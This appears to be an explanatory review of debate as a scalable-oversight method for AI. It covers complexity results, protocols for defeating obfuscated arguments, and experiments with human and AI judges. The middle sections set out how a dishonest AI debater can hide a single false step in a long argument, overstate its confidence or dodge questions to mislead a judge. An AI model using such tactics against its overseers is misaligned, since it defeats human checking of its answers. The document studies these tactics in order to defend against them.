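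In 2020, researchers added cross-examination to the game to prevent this. Bob may question copies of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which don't know what he will attack. For example, he can ask whether the second range includes 13. If they say yes, he attacks the overlap, and if they say no, he disputes the second count. If the copies contradict each other, he shows the judge the contradiction. So Alice has to settle the details of her argument in advance, much as the liar in the pixel game had to name a digit.

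Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that cross-examination extends debate in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The copies answer questions about any part of a solution, so nobody has to write it all down. If the solution is false, their answers will contain an error or a contradiction somewhere.

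### How much the judge has to read

In a simpler form of cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to work out how little the judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays optimally. It counts this reading in bits (single zeros or ones) and calls the minimum the *debate query complexity*.

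The proof represents the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. For a circuit with s gates, the proof describes a debate in which the judge needs to read at most log2(s) + 3 bits. Suppose Alice claims the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
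2. Bob accepts her work or names one gate. He can name a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, which takes log2(s) bits. The judge then reads what Alice wrote for this gate's output and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.
4. Bob wins if the output is wrong for those inputs, or if he named the final gate and its output is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

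If the true output is 0, Alice can write every value truthfully, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, she has to write a false value somewhere, because otherwise the final gate would show 1. The first false value in the order of the computation has true inputs, so it can't follow from them, and Bob wins by naming that gate.

A circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million) therefore requires at most 23 bits, and one with about a billion gates requires 33. The judge never repeats the computation and only needs to know how the gates are connected.

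The same method can shorten any debate with a polynomial-time judge. After the debaters argue as usual, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have performed on their statements, and Bob points to one step of it. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This number can't be lowered much further. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^k positions across all possible cases. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log2(n) bits. Choosing positions at random and accepting an error rate of one third could lower this minimum by at most 3 bits.

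The paper concludes that a question of a million bits takes only around 20 readings, however complex the problem is, but the proof doesn't support that figure for every problem. If the judge's original computation needed n³ gates for a question of n bits, the proven bound would be 63 readings. The judge would still read very little, but Alice's transcript remains enormous and Bob has to find the error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether real debates between language models follow this pattern, and whether the bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

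### What the guarantees depend on

All these results assume that the honest debater can find the best move. In the prime example, Bob had to know which of Alice's counts was false, which he might not be able to work out for a very large range. The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps, so it also covers debates that an honest system could win only by searching every possible solution. Without that much computation, Bob may face an obfuscated argument, which is a wrong argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

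In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone in PSPACE, because computer scientists generally expect a quantum computer to be able to simulate any physical machine efficiently. They argue that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world. The theorems also treat the judge's standards as known, whereas real debaters have to learn them from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a limited number of mistakes. These objections don't refute the theorems, but they weaken the inference that training will produce honest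 systems because honesty wins under optimal play.

The judge must also be right about the last small step. A judge who thought that 51 was prime would have accepted Alice's false total, having no other evidence to correct the mistake. Irving and colleagues consider a human judging a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to one inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing all the terms, just as anyone can see that "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply "all A are C".

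Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge such steps. People also tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Such errors can harm training, since Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in what the debaters learn.

Finally, the question must break down into parts that the debaters can dispute separately. Counts are ideal because the counts for the parts add up to the total. Irving and colleagues are less sure about questions that require weighing different kinds of evidence together, and they show that the halving method fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose a believable random outcome for every step and still arrive at an end result that almost never happens, leaving Bob no single step to call false.

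Even a question that can be broken into parts may leave Bob with too much to check. Li and colleagues imagine that a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the claim is false but Alice says that 66 papers meet this test, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

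## Preventing a debater from hiding a flaw

Alice lost the argument about prime numbers because Bob could always tell which of her two counts was false. When researchers tried debate with people in place of AIs, honest debaters often couldn't tell which of their opponent's claims was false. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they wanted to find rules that let a non-expert judge get correct answers from experts. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a problem they had not been able to fix.

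The debates were about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs or a ball on a string. The team chose judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead these judges, so the team changed the rules. It required debaters to state explicit claims and then argue about one of them, to stop them from dodging questions. Cross-examination stopped them from shifting the meaning of a claim. Dishonest debaters also exaggerated their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

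No rule change stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is false.

### How to build an argument with one false step

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. Then she makes two claims:

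1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F, so one of them must be wrong. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Bob can't tell which is wrong without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with one false, and as far as Bob knows it could be any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding it, he would have to check 973.

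The physics debaters did something similar in ordinary language. They looked for a sub-claim that sounded like something an honest expert would say and that had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had introduced so many false assumptions that the wrong answer followed easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they studied.

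Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of them. If he could always tell which, he could find the factor in about a thousand rounds of halving, but factoring a number this large is practically impossible.

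Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but he could dishonestly say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, one debater defends the argument, the other claims it has a flaw but can't point to it, and almost any step the judge checks is correct. The judge will therefore either reject good arguments by believing Bob or accept bad ones by requiring him to show the flaw.

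For RSA-2048, Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might still persuade the judge, because the proof that the quick test works is short and factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments were also long. In one case, the debater made around 30 claims and had still laid out less than half of the argument. A commenter on the post suggested a second debate about whether an argument is suspicious. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that the argument's approach makes things messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson.

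Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are wrong. The later repairs each take one of these two approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reader of the 2020 post proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can follow, so that each can quote the other's weak passages. In their 2024 paper on *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved what a rule like this can achieve. As in the circuit example, Alice writes out everything and Bob disputes one step, but here each step must be small enough for a person to judge.

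This prevents Alice from hiding a flaw. She can't write "there is no factor in this range" as a single step, because no person could judge it. She would have to write out up to 2^1024 individual divisions, which no computer could do. If an argument is short enough for Alice to write out, Bob can check it with a similar amount of work.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 theorem applied only if the honest debater also had unlimited power.

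People don't always agree, so the paper also covers judgements that involve chance. In its example, a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree it is flawed. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

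Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument and reverse the result. The proof therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings needed grows with K². Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to measure the raters' opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point. For a given K, the number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is far from practical, at least with the constants in this proof.

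Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They leave open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some questions.

The largest burden is the writing. An AI that produces a complex piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a limit in 2026 on how much the judge has to read, but it doesn't reduce how much the AI would have to write.

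### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single path through a large argument, but gives Bob an easier task. He only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
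2. Alice says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination. These estimates imply a new probability for the whole claim. If it differs from his old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
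4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with Bob's estimate for it.
5. After the last round, a human judges the claim that remains, and the result is compared with Bob's estimate in the same way.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. This fits his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. She has to choose a sub-claim without knowing which is false, so her choice will probably be true, in which case Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim into ten in the same way, he will be wrong by only one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little from an argument she can't check herself.

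Bob can also use the same method against a true claim. Suppose the claim holds only if all 100 of its sub-claims are true. Bob says that exactly one is false, and gives each a 1% chance of being that one. Even if Alice knows that all 100 are true, she can only show that his probability for whichever one she chooses is off by one percentage point. To prevent this, the proof requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that if Bob's probability for every sub-claim is off by at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. ρ is 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the sub-claims are true, and 100 for the example above, in which all 100 must be true.

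Stability matters only for getting true arguments accepted. An honest Bob can beat false arguments on average whether or not they are stable. But Alice may lose with a correct argument, even if she knows that every part of it is true, because it is not stable enough.

The rewards increase by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate more than recovers her earlier losses. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If Alice often lies, a good enough Bob can push her average reward below this level. A developer can therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded, provided Bob has learned to play well.

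That condition is a serious limitation. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. His size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, but for 99 it has 90 digits. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

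### Checking one sub-claim at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a random check. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now she also says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random for the next round. At the end, a human judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

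For the 99 papers, this gives Bob the one-in-four chance already described, because a lying Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. The advantage grows when the debate goes deeper. Suppose that whether a paper counts as support depends on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence on a majority of 99 simple observations. The full argument then rests on 99³, or 970,299, observations. If Alice always says that two thirds of the sub-claims are true, each of Bob's three random choices has at least a one-in-four chance of leading from one false claim to another. One debate therefore exposes her with a probability of at least 1/64. After about 190 debates the probability is 95%, and each debate needs only one human judgement.

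If Alice counts only 50 supporting papers, Bob no longer has to check them all, because he can reject her argument as too sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions of human judgement, because an argument that depends on every one of many uncertain judgements deserves suspicion. But if the literature really is split 50 to 49, an honest Alice will also lose with this argument and have to find another.

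Bob needs a measure of sensitivity that also works for arguments that aren't simple majority votes. He gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. In any set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, the weights must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

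With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, being wrong about any one of them could overturn the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about have a total weight of at least 1, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he doesn't need to work out where the flaw is.

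### Two ways in which the guarantee is stronger

The 2025 protocol guarantees honesty in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the equilibrium of a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. For every way Alice might lie, some version of Bob can beat her, but different lies may require different versions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice. If Bob falls behind, Alice may be rewarded for lies he hasn't yet learned to answer.

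In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob's random picks follow from the structure of Alice's argument, so he doesn't have to learn how this particular Alice lies. No lie can lower his chance of catching her below 1/ρ per round. An honest Alice always wins against any Bob if she can find an argument with low sensitivity and knows the answers to all the sub-claims. Li and colleagues expect this kind of guarantee to make training more stable.

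Another difference is that the 2025 theorem guarantees Alice's accuracy only on average over a collection of questions. If it guarantees that she is right on 99% of them, she could still be wrong on 10 out of 1,000, and these might be the ones that matter most. The 2026 theorem gives a *worst-case* guarantee, which applies to each question separately. If Alice gives a false answer to any question, repeated debates will probably expose it. A single debate can miss it because Bob picks at random, but the developer can make a miss as unlikely as they want by running more debates.

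### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with this kind of argument if human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the debaters and judge can ask what a person would say about a question but can't examine how the person arrives at the answer.

The proof favors the checking side by assuming that Bob is honest and works with the judge, and that both can see Alice's entire tree of claims. Suppose the tree has d levels and they ask m different questions about claims at the bottom. The proof shows that Alice can always reverse the conclusion with some set of false claims that their questions have at most an m/ρ^d chance of checking. If they miss those claims, they see exactly what they would have seen if Alice had told the truth. To be right 95% of the time whether or not Alice is lying, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions.

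These are the figures for three levels with 99 sub-claims at each split:

| What the conclusion needs at every split | Chance that one random path exposes a lie | Random paths needed for 95% | Fewest questions for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and Alice says 66 are true | at least 1/64 | about 190 | 53 |
| A majority, and Alice says 50 are true | at least 1/125,000 | about 374,000 | 112,500 |
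| All 99 | at least 1/970,299 | about 2.9 million | about 873,000 |

In the last row, even the best possible method would have to ask about nine tenths of the claims. Following random paths would take more questions than there are claims, because the paths often lead to the same claim twice.

Doubly-efficient debate does not break this lower bound, which counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. The judge would need only one human judgement for any of these trees, but Bob first has to predict what a person would say about all 970,299 claims.

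A judge can also run such checks by questioning a single AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols for this in *How to Avoid Debate*, objecting that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their main results cover computations whose outcome stays the same if a small share of the human judgements changes. The judge can then rely on spot checks, much like Bob in the 2026 protocol. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all.

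Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't make a single false step easier to find. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, only one answer in a thousand is about that step, however many people the judge asks about each step.

### Arguments that remain out of reach

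Long mathematical proofs are the clearest case that the two sampling-based repairs don't cover. If one lemma out of 10,000 is false, the theorem may be false, so the sensitivity is about 10,000. The claim that a large program has no security holes is similar, because a single hole makes it false. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such cases if Alice can write out every step and Bob can read them all. For example, a misplaced comma in a legal contract can cost millions, but an AI can read even a very long contract in full.

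The arguments that none of these methods can handle are those that are too long to write out in steps a person could judge and that a single error could overturn. Barnes and Christiano suspected something close to this in 2020, and they believed that many important decisions depend on such arguments. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to give a layperson a step-by-step argument for it in any reasonable time.

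The lower bound applies only to black-box judgement, so a checker whose rules are known could avoid it. Classical results on interactive proofs do this by using the internal structure of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because this would be like reading the code that implements that judgement. The rules of mathematics, however, are already explicit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, for all mathematical sub-claims and use probabilities only for the less precise ones. This would help only where debaters can separate the delicate parts of an argument from the rest and state them formally.

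## Testing whether debate helps the judge

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters argue well and that the judge gets the last small step right. Only experiments can show whether real judges reach better verdicts after reading a debate. To score the verdicts, researchers need questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way around this in 2021. In *sandwiching*, a capable AI system's ability falls between that of a non-expert, who has to supervise it, and that of an expert, who knows the right answers. The non-expert answers questions with the AI's help, using the method the researchers want to test. The researchers then compare the results with the expert's answers. The expert must stay out of the process until then, because the method is meant for work that no expert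 can check.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried this with an ordinary chat. Participants could talk to an AI assistant known to be unreliable while answering exam questions from many subjects and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and also better than they did without it. People can evidently benefit from a model they don't fully trust, even when it has no opponent to correct it.

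Today's AI systems are not better than people at everything, so researchers have to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. They can hide a text from the judge, choose topics the judge knows little about, use a smaller model as the judge, or let only the debaters reason at length or use tools. Zachary Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that future systems will probably surpass people in many abilities at once, so hiding a text is a poor substitute for the advantage those systems would have.

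### What to compare debate with

A judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate may have been just as accurate without it, so the simplest test is to compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone. This comparison doesn't show whether the judge needed two debaters, since one adviser might have helped as much. Researchers therefore also compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and has no opponent.

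In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer to argue for, and half of the time that answer is wrong. This makes debate look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and the judge believes whatever the consultant says. With assigned answers, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant argues for the model's own answer, a setup called *open consultancy*, the judge will be right 80% of the time. A debate that gets the judge to 70% would then be 20 points better than consultancy with assigned answers and 10 points worse than open consultancy.

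Assigning answers shows how a judge copes with an adviser who is trying to mislead. But a developer who wants to know what a second AI would add to an ordinary training setup should compare debate with open consultancy.

### Early experiments

The first tests with human judges used QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that reading one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer the questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then let only the debaters read the text, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped both human and AI judges in this setting. Their judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

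In these experiments, the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. If the question is why a character left home, one sentence from the text may settle it, and a debater has a strong incentive to quote that sentence if the opponent leaves it out. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, which a search tool might also have done.

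Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other questions where the debaters' main advantage over the judge was greater ability. Debate beat consultancy by less on these questions, and it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

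Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to find out why debate works in some cases and fails in others. A generator wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, using the same model, could agree or disagree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They hid no information from the judge and did not assign positions to the models. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same solutions but had no critic.

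The study used 976 programming contest problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A puzzle answer counts as right only if every cell matches.

Because average accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate, Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores:

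F1 for right solutions = 2 × right accepted / (2 × right accepted + wrong accepted + right rejected)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong rejected / (2 × wrong rejected + wrong accepted + right rejected)

If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything gets 0.82 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A perfect judge gets 1. These are the results for the five pairs, where the share of wrong solutions accepted follows from the error rates in the paper:

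| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 61% → 33% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 49% → 22% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 70% → 47% |
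| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 42% → 42% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 38% → 43% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, debate mainly reduced false positives, which do the most damage in training. About 74 of every 100 solutions in the first pair were right. The judge accepted 70 of these after either consultancy or debate, but it also accepted 16 wrong solutions after consultancy and only 9 after debate. The share of accepted solutions that were right rose from about 81% to 89%.

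Adding a second consultant did not have this effect. Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently solve and defend each programming problem. The judge in the first pair improved by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance, and the smallest judge got worse.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The first is that the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is after seeing only the solution. This is different from the generation-verification gap, which means that a model is better at checking solutions than at writing them. All five debater models had that gap, but in the two unsuccessful pairs the critics were no better at checking solutions than the judges, so they had nothing to add.

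Second, the judge has to check what the critic claims. In one programming problem, the generator had to build a tree, a branching network, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted a faulty program. The critic pointed out that the program treated impossible totals as possible. With three nodes, for example, the smallest total is 5. The judge calculated this minimum itself, tried a total of 3, and rejected the program when it produced a tree with a total of 5.

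The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table of test cases that described the program as having a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and note whether they had done any checking of their own. Among correct verdicts, the three successful judges had checked in at least 88% of cases with consultancy and at least 91% with debate. The gpt-oss judge fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, and the smallest judge from 67% to 53%. These two seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking. No person verified Claude's ratings, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a small rating error to explain.

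Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first opinion gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. For the Claude pair, the short version cost an estimated $0.76 per puzzle and the full debate $1.55. These results apply only to verdicts from models that had not trained on the game, since rebuttals could still be useful in training. They are also weak evidence about the multi-round protocols in the theorems, because the solutions here were short enough for one critic to check directly.

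The gain from debate depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. In the first pair, the judge's original instructions were to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own test, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. Shorter instructions reduced the advantage of debate from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Using a judge the same size as the debaters reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes reduced it to a statistically insignificant 1.9. Macro-F1 with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82.

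In all three successful pairs, judges who saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. Debate raised a weak judge nearly to the critic's level, as scalable oversight requires when the critic is much more capable than the judge. But there were only five pairs, and the successful ones were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate their two conditions from general ability.

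### People and AI systems as judges

A patient judge can trace a program alone, but can't work out facts from the transcript. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one says that the country funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable.

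Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the assigned statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers recruited people online and told them not to look anything up. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

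The study had 507 participants in five experiments. The main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people changing from the wrong statement to the right one and four changing the other way. Most of the improvement came from people with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

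This is good evidence that reading a debate corrected some mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people can judge these debates well. Getting 53 answers right out of 92 is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain, because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The difference between the groups' final accuracies is small enough to be chance.

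People also became more confident, whether or not they became more accurate. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although accuracy did not rise. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Confidence still helped somewhat in identifying the better verdicts. Among people who had read a debate, alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. A training loop could use only these high-confidence verdicts, but in this case it would have to discard almost three quarters of all the verdicts.

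AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast between people and AI than these numbers support. The larger AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had few mistakes to correct. Even after debate, they were right 79–96% of the time, far more often than the human judges.

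To give the AI judges more to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, but it did not help Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for the Claude judges with the false belief and rose from 91% to 93% for those with the true belief. The instructions told judges to answer from their assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that did not change its mind may only have been following the first instruction.

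### Groups of judges

Individual judgement is unreliable, so Carro and colleagues tested whether groups would be more accurate. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never voted together, so the researchers calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

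Arithmetic explains much of this advantage over individuals. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. Voting therefore helps when most judges are more likely to be right than wrong, but otherwise it does harm, and adding judges can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them share. In the study, groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% for the other groups.

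Discussing a debate after reading it did not help people further. In small groups that talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy was 63% before and 62% after, although confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI systems went from 54% to 57% accuracy, a change that could also be due to chance.

AI judges tended to give in to the majority. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, forcing the judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

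Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of seven judges drawn from five different models, but it did not help groups of seven identical models. The judges in the mixed groups also had different made-up personal backgrounds, so the different models may not be the only reason. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement.

### Agreement and conflict between the studies

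The explanation that best fits these experiments is that debate helps by giving judges information they lack and can use, such as a quotation from a hidden text or a bug they can confirm by running through the code. Judges have little to gain when the critic knows no more than they do, as with gpt-oss, or when they already know most of the answers, as with the larger AI judges of factual claims.

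One-sided advice also proved risky across the studies. Elasky and colleagues found that when judges heard only the generator's defence, most of their errors were accepting wrong solutions. In the human experiment, consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

The results conflict over how weak the judge can be. Debate helped people who knew little about the subject, but it did not help the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge and seemed to make small open models worse judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports a similar problem with weak AI judges. It tested a method in which two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge checked the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but scored 3.7 and 2.8 points below debate for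 stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two skilled opponents.

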